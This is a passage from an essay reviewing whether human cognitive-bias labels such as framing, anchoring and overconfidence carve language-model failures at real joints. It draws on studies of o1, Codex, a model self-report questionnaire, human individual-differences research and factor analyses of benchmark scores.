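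Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, which might remove the traces of word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this type. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

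The rarity of the task mattered much less. On five pairs of tasks, o1-preview did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. But it was close to perfect on many of them, which could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, the model was clearly better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, although it got nearly all of both right.

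These results date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication on later models. Today's models are much stronger, and when a model can write and run a short program to decode a message, the oddness of the message should not affect the result. The pattern may persist only in harder tasks, or in those that no program can do.

### Shared training, different mechanisms

A critic can object that failures with a common origin in training may still have different mechanisms. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggest two ways probability might affect o1. The model may drift towards likely wording as it writes, or it may favour the more plausible answer when it selects between lines of reasoning. An intervention that stopped the drift might not change how the model selects answers. "Sensitivity to output probability" could then, like "jade", be one name for two different things.

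People are sensitive to probability too, so a category drawn from models' training needn't be unique to models. When people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less affected than models on tasks such as ciphers, but didn't test any people.

The reply is that McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve and leave open which computation solves it. They say explicitly that a model need not carry out the multiplication in Bayes' rule. They made their predictions in advance, and the prediction about outputs held in every experiment that tested it, including reversing sentences, decoding Pig Latin and counting. In the counting task, accuracy depended more on how common a number is in text than on how large it is. These results are good evidence that the cases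 belong together for predicting errors, but they don't show that one repair would fix them all. Showing that would require an intervention inside the model.

### Judging models by human standards

Tests designed for people can also lead researchers to mislabel a failure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the same problem for abilities rather than biases. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model failed a test because it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

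Their main example concerns analogies between strings of letters, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models had trouble counting, and a label such as "poor analogical reasoning" would lead anyone trying to fix the failure to work on the wrong problem.

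Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, their term for assuming that a model isn't really competent if it reaches the right answer by a method people don't use. A model that learned a general way of adding numbers that no person has ever used would still be able to add. Similarly, a model could fully meet the definition of overconfidence through a process with no human counterpart. A label could therefore name a mechanism in models even if that mechanism doesn't match human psychology.

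The way researchers test a model can change the result. To find out whether a model tracks grammar, they can ask it which of two sentences is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task on top of using grammar. Similarly, a model's answers to questions about its own behaviour may be a poor guide to that behaviour.

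### A questionnaire written for models

Earlier researchers found that models' answers to human personality questionnaires don't predict what the models do, and that the factors found in people often don't appear in the models' answers. Either models' descriptions of themselves are uninformative, or the questionnaires ask about the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested these explanations with a questionnaire about things that language models are known to do.

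Contreras began with 12 tendencies described in research on AI safety and evaluation, such as agreeing with users to please them, refusing harmless requests and hedging. Each tendency has 20 direct statements, which the model rates from 1 to 5, and 5 scenarios, in which it picks one of four responses, for a total of 300 items. One statement reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Contreras gave each item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time, to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

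A factor analysis of the 240 direct statements produced five factors, which drew on 100 of the statements. Contreras then had the 25 models reply to 20 everyday prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. Three language models acting as judges rated all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high scorer reports | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with judge models |
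|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting to the user, structuring answers | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | keeping to the request, withholding judgement | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | caution, refusing ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | originality, confidence, opinions | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | disclaimers, preambles, offers of more help | .40 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to those ratings. Unreliable human ratings can't explain this, because they were reliable enough that correlations with the questionnaire could have reached .55 to .78, depending on the factor. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below the average model on guardedness, while people rated it far above average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models its correlation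 of .40 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

The questionnaire had looked excellent by the usual internal checks. Contreras ran the factor analysis separately on the first 15 administrations and the last 15, and the loadings of each factor matched almost perfectly, with a similarity of at least .957 out of 1. This check tests whether the same 25 models answer consistently, but it can't show that a different set of models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the similarity for Verbosity fell to .611. Contreras also had to use some judgement in choosing five factors. A standard procedure suggested 19, most of them small and apparently due to the format of the items. The five-factor model also fitted the second half of the data poorly by conventional measures.

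The most damaging result is that the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same tendency, with a mean correlation of −.067. A model that agreed with statements about hedging was no more likely than any other to choose the hedged response in a scenario. The questionnaire therefore fails the check on convergent validity that Campbell and Fiske called for, even before anyone compares its results with behaviour.

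Contreras concludes that the gap comes from self-report, since human vocabulary can no longer explain it. Someone who favours model-based categories could accept this and still defend the categories, with some justification, because people and judge models could recognise them in the replies. But the raters scored only one statement for each factor, so their ratings can't show whether behaviour divides into these five groups or some other set. The evidence for the five factors comes entirely from how models describe themselves.

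A category isn't valid just because it came from studying models. The questionnaire items were written for models and the factors came from models' answers, but those factors may describe only a style of answering questionnaires. A list of model behaviours can also still use concepts from human psychology, as Contreras's 12 tendencies do with "catastrophizing" and "warmth and rapport". Output probability has better support because McCoy and colleagues used it to predict errors and then checked the predictions against models' behaviour.

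That check also has to be independent. Self-reports on Responsiveness correlated .53 with the judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference is barely statistically significant, but a researcher who used only judge models would have thought this part of the questionnaire worked.

### Labels as search tools

A researcher can also keep the human labels but use them only to search for failures. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used four human biases to suggest ways that code-writing models might fail. For each bias, they changed a programming request in a way they suspected would cause a related error, then checked whether accuracy fell and whether the output contained the predicted error. Most of their tests used Codex, an early OpenAI model, and some also used Salesforce's CodeGen.

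The framing effect led Jones and Steinhardt to test whether models rely on irrelevant information. In front of each of 164 programming problems, they put an unrelated function that ended in a useless line, such as an instruction to print "Hello world!". Codex solved 32.9 per cent of the original problems, but only 2.4 to 10.6 per cent with the extra function, depending on the useless line. On average, it copied that line into its answer 81 per cent of the time.

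This has little in common with framing in people, because Codex was copying nearby code. The loose fit doesn't matter for Jones and Steinhardt's purposes, because the comparison led them to an error they could measure.

Jones and Steinhardt also used availability bias to guess that Codex would fall back on programs that are common in its training data. Programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add them and then square the total, so they asked for both orders, using several operations. Accuracy was 50 per cent for the order they took to be common and 17 per cent for the other. In three-quarters of the cases where reversing the order caused an error, Codex wrote the program for the usual order. This looks like the effect that McCoy and colleagues later predicted from training alone. The human label helped them find a real failure, but the likely explanation is the frequency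 of certain programs in the training data, not anything resembling human recall.

The most worrying failure came from attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for a program that deletes only files importing all of several named software packages. With one or two packages, Codex got it right 90 per cent of the time. With three or more, at least 80 per cent of its programs deleted the wrong files, typically because they checked for any one of the packages, or only for the first. Codex is long out of date, but it is useful to find this kind of error before anyone runs the program, whatever the error is called.

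Someone who uses labels only as search tools can't assume that one fix will cover every case under a label. Jones and Steinhardt discuss two such cases under framing. Codex copied unrelated functions from its prompt, and GPT-3's choices depended on whether a question was worded in terms of saving people or not saving them. Removing the unrelated functions would stop Codex from copying them, but there is no reason to think it would change GPT-3's choices. Each remedy has to be tested on each kind of failure. On this view, appointing a safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' agent teams was a good idea that happened to work, and the term "diffusion of responsibility" didn't guarantee that it would.

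Jones and Steinhardt also accept that a search guided by human biases will miss some failures, and say that researchers will need methods that start from the models as well.

### Why would a mere search tool work?

The labels could reliably lead to failures without corresponding to anything in models. Codex failed two-thirds of the original problems, and almost any disturbance might have made it worse, in which case a list of random changes could have worked as well as a list of biases. Jones and Steinhardt can reply that they predicted which wrong answer would appear, and that copying a particular useless line 81 per cent of the time does not look random. But they had no comparison group. A better test would give one team a list of human biases, another a list of predictions based on how models are trained, and a third a set of random changes, then count the distinct failures each team found.

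There is also a practical worry that provisional labels tend to become permanent. Once a failure is published as a framing effect, readers will assume that what they know about framing applies to it. In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, Boyle (2023) offers a way to keep a label provisional without making it meaningless. Boyle treats the human abilities that scientists look for in animals and machines as investigative kinds, groups of things that researchers presume belong together because of some underlying mechanism or structure. Researchers begin their search with that presumption, and may find one natural kind, several or none.

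Boyle's example is insight. People sometimes solve a problem suddenly after being stuck, and psychologists have looked for the same ability in animals. But the "aha!" moment may be only a feeling that accompanies several ordinary ways of solving problems. If so, researchers could decide that insight doesn't exist, that the word covers several different things, or that insight is the feeling rather than a way of solving problems. The second conclusion seems right for "framing" in Jones and Steinhardt's experiments, where the word covers both copying irrelevant code and responding to how a choice is worded.

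Millière and Rathkopf use Boyle's idea to defend model-based categories against the objection that human thought is the only proper yardstick, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they deny that a model's abilities must match them to count. As researchers learn more about the mechanisms inside models, they may develop new categories suited to machines. If so, the two positions are less opposed than they appear, because a search that begins with human labels could end with categories drawn from models.

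Starting from mechanisms wouldn't avoid every argument, though. Some animal researchers have proposed dropping questions such as "do rats have empathy?" and asking only which component mechanisms rats share with people. Boyle replies that it can be just as hard to agree on whether two species share a mechanism as on whether they share an ability. Researchers will have the same difficulty comparing two language models, or two prompts given to one model, until they say how similar two computations have to be to count as the same.

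### Taxonomies that mix the two

In practice, researchers use both sorts of category side by side. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures in two ways. The first is by type of reasoning, which may be informal, formal or embodied (concerned with the physical world). The second is by whether a failure is fundamental to how models work, limited to one application, or a matter of inconsistent answers to slightly different prompts.

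The rows under informal reasoning come mostly from psychology and include cognitive biases, working memory and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. The rows under formal reasoning include counting, arithmetic and the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't supply "B is A". The reversal curse was first described in language models. As a result, a failure's place in the table depends partly on whether its discoverers were thinking about psychology. Counting errors and errors caused by odd wording are in different parts of the survey, although McCoy and colleagues trace both to training on word prediction.

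Song and colleagues also list Jones and Steinhardt's work as evidence of framing effects, which they define as different results from logically equivalent prompts. The definition fits the small test on GPT-3 but not the main experiment on Codex, where the prompts contained an extra function and weren't simply reworded.

The mixture is clearest in the survey's account of causes. Song and colleagues treat cognitive biases as one category but give them three sources: human errors in the training text, the design of the network, and feedback from biased human raters. Their example of a design bias is sensitivity to the order in which a prompt presents information. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which can favour some positions over others whatever the training text contains. The survey groups this order bias with anchoring, as a psychologist might. But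 while removing biased writing from the training text could weaken a bias learned from people, it would leave this source of order bias in place.

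## Whether the categories hold together in people

Psychologists identified most biases through experiments in which people, on average, made a particular mistake. These experiments show that the mistake is common, but they can't show whether everything called anchoring has one cause, or whether anchoring and overconfidence have different causes. If the labels don't correspond to mechanisms in people, there is less reason to expect them to do so in language models.

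Most of the human evidence comes from studies of individual differences, in which researchers give many people several tests and see whether those who make one kind of mistake also tend to make another. *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, 2015) tested 243 undergraduates on seven biases: anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is), hindsight bias (thinking an outcome was more predictable than it was), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and the sunk cost effect (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it).

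The students showed all seven biases, and every scale except hindsight bias had a reliability above .70. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between people rather than chance. Yet the correlations between biases were all below .20, so anchoring scores accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variance in scores for any other bias. A factor analysis produced two factors, but Teovanović and colleagues doubted that the two factors were robust.

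These results count against a single tendency to think irrationally. They support the separate labels, since scores for different biases should not correlate strongly if the biases are distinct. But each bias had only one scale, so nobody could check whether different kinds of test for the same bias measure the same thing, as Campbell and Fiske would require.

### Rewording the questions

Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, wrote two versions of a survey with one question for each of 13 biases. The versions differed only in their wording and stories. Both put the reader in the role of a manager, and each question offered four answers, one of them correct. The researchers gave one version to each of 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian university students.

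The two versions gave different results, although the results should have been similar if both measured the same biases. On the anchoring question, 49 per cent of people avoided the bias in one version and 76 per cent in the other. On the question about Linda the bank teller, which tests for the conjunction fallacy, the figures were 32 and 8 per cent. The biases also grouped differently, with anchoring forming its own factor in one version and sharing a factor with base-rate neglect in the other. The total scores had reliabilities of only .37 and .23.

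The rewriting might have spoiled the questions, so Aczel and colleagues ran a second study with questions already published by other researchers. They made three questionnaires that tested the same seven biases with different questions, one per bias, and gave them to 527 people. The reliabilities were even lower, between −.004 and .16. One of the biases was insensitivity to sample size, which means forgetting that small samples vary more than large ones. On its three questions, 28, 17 and 82 per cent of people avoided the bias, so someone who used only the third would think it was rare.

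### Noise or independence?

Low correlations between biases can mean that the biases are independent, or that the tests are too noisy to reveal a connection. The standard formula for the effect of noise, called attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

where the true correlation is the one that two error-free tests would show.

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) lists the reliabilities of many bias tests, including the scales that Teovanović and colleagues used. The reliability was .77 for the 24-question anchoring scale and .76 for the 8-question sunk cost scale. If anchoring and the sunk cost effect were one trait, their true correlation would be 1 and the two scales should have correlated at √(.77 × .76) = .76. The observed correlation was below .20, which puts the true correlation below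 about .26. Noise can't explain a gap that large, so the two biases seem to vary independently among students.

Shorter tests are less reliable. By the usual formula for test length, a single question from the anchoring scale would have a reliability of about .12, and a single sunk cost question about .28. The two questions would correlate at only √(.12 × .28) = .18 even if they measured exactly the same trait. The surveys by Aczel and colleagues had one question for each bias, so their weak correlations are about what either explanation predicts. But the share of people avoiding one bias ranged from 17 to 82 per cent. Noise doesn't explain that difference, so it must come from the questions or from what people took them to mean.

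Researchers often don't report how reliable their measures of bias are. Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in bias. Of the 78 that used several questions to measure a bias, only 14 reported the reliability of the scores. Most of the reported reliabilities were above .70, but those for framing and sunk cost tests were repeatedly lower.

### What do the biases share?

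Some researchers do find a general factor, but whether one appears depends partly on which tasks they analyse. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, used six tasks designed to measure decision-making competence, such as applying decision rules and resisting sunk costs. A single general factor fitted performance on these tasks reasonably well. When the researchers added four more bias tasks, two factors fitted better. They interpreted one as lacking useful knowledge, such as the rules of probability, and the other as having misleading knowledge.

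In the two studies reported in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022) found that a single factor described their tasks best, but that it was weak. It correlated most strongly with numerical skill and actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. They concluded that the tasks had "very little in common" and that these two attributes explained most of what the tasks did share.

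Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. One of their seven tasks includes the puzzle of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A person gives the wrong answer if they feel sure of the first number that comes to mind, if they act without being very sure, or if they can't work out the right number. So the researchers measured 250 students' reasoning ability, their usual level of confidence, and how confident they had to be before acting on an answer. After controlling for these three measures, they found that performance on the seven tasks was no longer correlated. The correlations seem to have come from general features of thinking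 and deciding rather than from a mechanism for bias.

The best evidence for a distinct factor comes from Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They gave 331 people four tests of rationality and ten of intelligence, memory and attention. The rationality tests were the card puzzle about vowels and even numbers, a set of problems like the one about Linda, and two tests of base-rate neglect.

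In one of the base-rate tests, a researcher picks someone at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men. The description of the person sounds like a man, but "woman" is still the better answer. In the other, 1 per cent of people have skin cancer, and a test gives the right result 99.5 per cent of the time. People who ignore the base rate think that someone who tests positive is 99.5 per cent likely to have cancer. The right figure is

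(.01 × .995) / (.01 × .995 + .99 × .005) = .67

People who did better on the first of these tests did slightly worse on the second, with a correlation of −.16. Both tests were unreliable (.46 and .44), but unreliability weakens a correlation and doesn't reverse its sign. Correcting for it strengthens the correlation to about −.36. The second test also correlated negatively with the other rationality tests and the intelligence tests, and earlier researchers had seen the same pattern. Whatever the reason, "base-rate neglect" seems to cover two different things here.

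Burgoyne and colleagues left out the second base-rate test and fitted one factor to the remaining three. Three tests give three correlations to fit with three loadings, so the factor was almost bound to fit. The Linda-type problems loaded most heavily on it (.86) and the card puzzle much less (.33). The factor correlated .54 with general intelligence, so the two share 29 per cent of their variance. The three tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the effect of intelligence. This overlap may reflect a real skill in reasoning about probability, but Burgoyne and colleagues accept that similar question formats could have inflated it.

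### Three kinds of overconfidence

Some psychologists think the trouble lies in where the labels draw their boundaries. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers had used one word for three errors:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people, such as believing you came top of a class in which half the students beat you.
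- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right answer, to questions such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges do.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions, which suggests they are not a single trait. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe that others did better. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own scores but wrongly believe that they did better than others.

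Moore and Healy explain this reversal without assuming that people want to feel superior. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and they all score 2. Each person senses that it went badly but knows this impression could be wrong, so they guess that they scored between 2 and 5, say 3. They know even less about how other people did, so their guess about others stays closer to 5, say 4. They have overestimated their own score and underplaced themselves. If the quiz had been easy and everyone had scored 8, the same reasoning would have led them to guess 7 for themselves and 6 for others, so they would have underestimated their own score and overplaced themselves. One process can therefore make people look overconfident by one measure and underconfident by another.

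Overprecision is more persistent. Its size depends on how researchers ask the question, but it rarely reverses into underprecision. Many studies can't separate it from overestimation, because they ask people how sure they are of each answer. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that absinthe is a precious stone is both too sure of a fact and too sure of having answered correctly. Tests that ask a language model for its confidence in each answer mix the two errors in the same way. They also don't measure overplacement, which requires the model to compare itself with others.

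Even the narrower categories may be too broad. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found that people's overconfidence was somewhat stable across topics and over time. But different measures of overprecision barely agreed, which is the pattern that worried Campbell and Fiske.

On the other side, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report substantial evidence for "core overconfidence", a trait that remains stable over both short and long periods. They accept that single measures correlate only modestly. This is compatible with a stable trait because many weakly correlated measures can add up to a reliable total score. For example, twenty measures that correlated with each other at .15 would give a total score with a reliability of .78.

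A reliable total score shows that the measures share something, but what they share could be a habit of answering. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, found that much of the reported link between psychiatric traits and unusually high or low confidence may come from careless answers and from people who favour one end of every scale, whether it measures symptoms or confidence. Meyer and colleagues found a stronger habit of the same sort in language models.

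### Splitting confirmation bias, or extending it

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already thinks, may also need dividing. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, measured it in how 200 people searched for information, weighed evidence and remembered it. They used three tasks, which gave nine scores per person. People solved the card puzzle, tested a rule about number sequences, and chose questions to find out about someone's personality.

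The nine scores correlated at .22 on average. Three related factors, one for each process, fitted the scores better than a single factor, and adding a general factor did not reliably improve the fit. Teovanović and Berthet therefore call confirmation bias an umbrella term. In the same year, *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) reported an experiment of the same design. Scores for the same process again agreed better than scores from the same task, but this time the researchers concluded that a common factor does underlie the scores, "at least to some extent".

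The disagreement is mostly about how strongly scores must correlate to share a label. In the data that Teovanović and Berthet published, the correlation averages .30 between two scores for the same process, .26 between two scores from the same task, and .16 between two scores that share neither. All nine scores have a little in common, and sharing a process raises the correlation only slightly more than sharing a task does. Someone could reasonably describe this pattern as one loose category or as three.

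In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) propose merging biases that psychologists have studied separately. They suggest that 17 biases could come from six basic beliefs, together with a general tendency to process information in ways that fit what one already believes. For example, people who believe that they see the world correctly will tend to think that bias is mainly a problem for others (the bias blind spot). They will also tend to find a balanced news report slanted, because it departs from what they take to be true (the hostile media bias). On this account, the two biases differ only in what the researcher asks about.

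This would be a great simplification, but so far it is a proposal, and it competes with other explanations. Oeberst and Imhoff trace the better-than-average effect, a form of overplacement, to the belief "I am good". That belief doesn't predict that people will place themselves below average on hard tasks such as juggling, but Moore and Healy's explanation does. The list also leaves out anchoring, framing and sunk costs, three of the biases researchers most often look for in language models.

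### When is an answer an error?

Every bias score also depends on a decision about which answers are wrong. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that Kahneman and Tversky applied norms too narrowly, without regard to the situation or to what people took the question to mean. The Linda problem asks for the probability of a single case. When people are asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and feminists, far fewer make the mistake. Gigerenzer takes this as a sign that the question's format causes much of the error. He also argues that terms such as "representativeness", Kahneman and Tversky's name for judging by resemblance, are too vague to describe a mental process.

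The objection is stronger for some biases than for others. In the group of 996 women and 4 men, the description would have to fit men 249 times as often as women before "man" became as likely as "woman", so it seems fairly safe to call "man" an error. It is less safe to call overestimation an error. In Moore and Healy's example, a person who guesses 3 after scoring 2 has drawn a sensible conclusion from poor information, and only someone who knows the true score would see a mistake.

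Scoring can create false categories even when everyone accepts the norm. Aczel and colleagues discuss a question about a slot machine that pays out one time in ten and a player who has just won three times in a row. People who commit the gambler's fallacy think her luck must now turn. Others make the opposite mistake and think she is on a winning streak, but the usual scoring counts both answers as the gambler's fallacy. A test scored this way could easily fail to correlate with anything.

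### From people to models

Overconfidence includes both overestimation, such as expecting too high a test score, and overprecision, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, but people can show one without the other. So if researchers stop a model from overestimating its test scores and it still gives ranges that are too narrow, the problem may be the category itself, not a difference between models and people. To show a real difference, they would have to start with a category whose parts occur together in people. Few of the familiar categories have met that standard, and those that come closest are narrow and tied to one way of asking the question.

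However, the human results don't prove that each bias has its own mechanism. If one mechanism added 10 points to everyone's anchoring and hindsight scores, and only factors specific to each test made people's scores differ, the two scores would be uncorrelated, yet removing the mechanism would lower both. Correlations between people reveal only causes that vary from person to person, so a bias that affects nearly everyone equally could be central to human thinking without showing up in them.

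Correlated scores can also mislead, because two separate mechanisms will produce them if both work better in people who reason well. People who get the same score, or who show the same bias in reverse, may be using different mental processes. Most people find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, but *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* describes research in which a minority found repeated statements less believable. The researchers concluded that the two reactions probably came from different mental processes, although both would count as an effect of repetition.

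Researchers who compare scores across many models without intervening inside them face the same difficulty as psychologists who compare scores across many people.

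## Whether failures vary together across models

The best data on how scores correlate across models concern abilities rather than biases. They show that such correlations are hard to interpret even when there are many models to compare.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain this. Language models show a similar pattern. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of .56 between tasks. Three related factors explained 82 per cent of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next token). But the three-factor model fit the data poorly, scoring .70 on a standard index of fit when researchers usually want at least .90.

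The correlations with instruction tuning do suggest that the three abilities are distinct. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of .44) but lower on language modelling (−.50). A single ability behind both sets of tasks wouldn't correlate with tuning in opposite directions.

Two of the tasks were tests of bias. BBQ checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA whether it repeats popular misconceptions. Scores on both, like scores on two sets of mathematics problems, depended almost entirely on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models have to work out the answers to these tests instead of relying on stored knowledge. If so, a low score may reflect weak reasoning in general rather than a particular bias, much as Jackson and colleagues found for seven bias tasks in people. Neither test measures anchoring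 or overconfidence, so the result may not extend to those biases.

Studies with more models have found a stronger general factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. According to Kearns, they first tried to sort the tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They got one with a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

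*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above .76 on this factor, so any two should correlate at about .58 (.76 × .76) or more.

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of .79 between benchmarks in the same category and .68 between those in different categories, a surprisingly small difference. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this would be some evidence for the categories, but not much.

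### Is the general factor just size?

Larger models do better on most tasks, and this alone could produce a general factor. If two tests have nothing in common except that each correlates .8 with model size, they will correlate with each other at .8 × .8 = .64, even if separate parts of the model handle each test.

Kearns examined this possibility using 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include following a set of objects as they change places, detecting sarcasm and judging causes. An ordinary factor analysis found five factors, one of which accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. Size explained 47 per cent of the variation between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size, and built a statistical model that treats size as a separate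 variable.

The first step is to transform the scores. All the questions are multiple choice, so even the worst model gets some right by guessing, and no model can score above 100 per cent. In between, accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models get larger. Kearns straightens the curve with

transformed score = log[(score − chance) / (1 − score)]

and then shifts and rescales the result for each task. With five options, chance is .20. A rise from .60 to .65 adds .25 to the transformed score, while a rise from .90 to .95 adds .76, because progress is harder near the top.

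Next, Kearns lets each ability depend on size:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

The weight measures how quickly an ability grows with model size. Doubling the number of parameters adds .69 times the weight to the ability, whether the model starts with 1 billion parameters or 50 billion. The remainder accounts for differences between models of the same size.

The last step is ordinary factor analysis, in which each transformed score depends on several abilities:

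transformed score = loading 1 × ability 1 + loading 2 × ability 2 + … + error

Size can therefore affect a score only through the abilities behind it. The error term accounts for anything specific to one task, such as confusing instructions.

This model has no dominant factor. Its three largest abilities account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The first covers simple counting and reading information from tables, and appears even in fairly small models. The second covers tasks such as recognising sarcasm and judging causes. The third covers keeping track of a situation over several steps, and is mostly confined to the largest models.

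Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But a version with the transformed scores and no size variable gave almost the same result, with shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the transformation. All three abilities also still increase with size, which could make them correlate with each other.

A simpler check by Kearns is more helpful. For each task, Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict from its actual score, then correlated the differences across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but much of it remains. The rest could reflect a real general ability or other advantages, such as more or better training text.

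### Release dates and developers

Release date can have the same effect as model size. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so pooling old and new models raises the correlations between benchmarks.

Developers of the leading models mostly don't publish model sizes, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The data came from a leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. In a three-factor solution, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the factor's share dropped by 14.9 points, to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per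 cent interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true effect could be large or zero.

Zhu studied four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks that require tools. To test whether they measure anything distinct, Zhu checked whether they form a factor of their own, keeping only factors stronger than those found in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. Only one factor met this threshold, so the analysis found no separate economic factor.

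Another way is to hide one economic benchmark and predict its scores from the other eleven. Zhu did this with the plain average of the eleven, which explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and with three factors drawn from them, which explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but statistically reliable with linear prediction methods. With decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately overall, the plain average did better.

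The two results don't really conflict. A second factor needed a strength of about 1.57 to pass Zhu's first test, and the strongest candidate reached .91. A factor too weak to pass could still exist and improve predictions a little. But the three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by about as much. The improvement therefore shows that one average leaves something out, but it is no evidence that "economic" is a real category.

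The number of factors also depends on how researchers decide which to keep. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that used different rules and found eight factors.

Even a factor that recurs may have an uninteresting cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a large general component and a second, borderline one associated with Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, but bad at tasks involving images and perhaps at mathematics. Anthropic's putting more effort into agentic tasks than into images is a more likely explanation than a shared mechanism, since there is no obvious reason why the computations that make a model good at using tools should make it bad at interpreting images. If so, the component reflects the company's priorities, and there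 is no reason to expect a matching mechanism inside Claude.

A developer's habits could create a false category of failures in the same way. If one company trained its models both to hedge and to resist pressure from users, hedging and sycophancy would be negatively correlated across models on the market, even if the two behaviours were unrelated within each model.

### Thirty biases and twenty models

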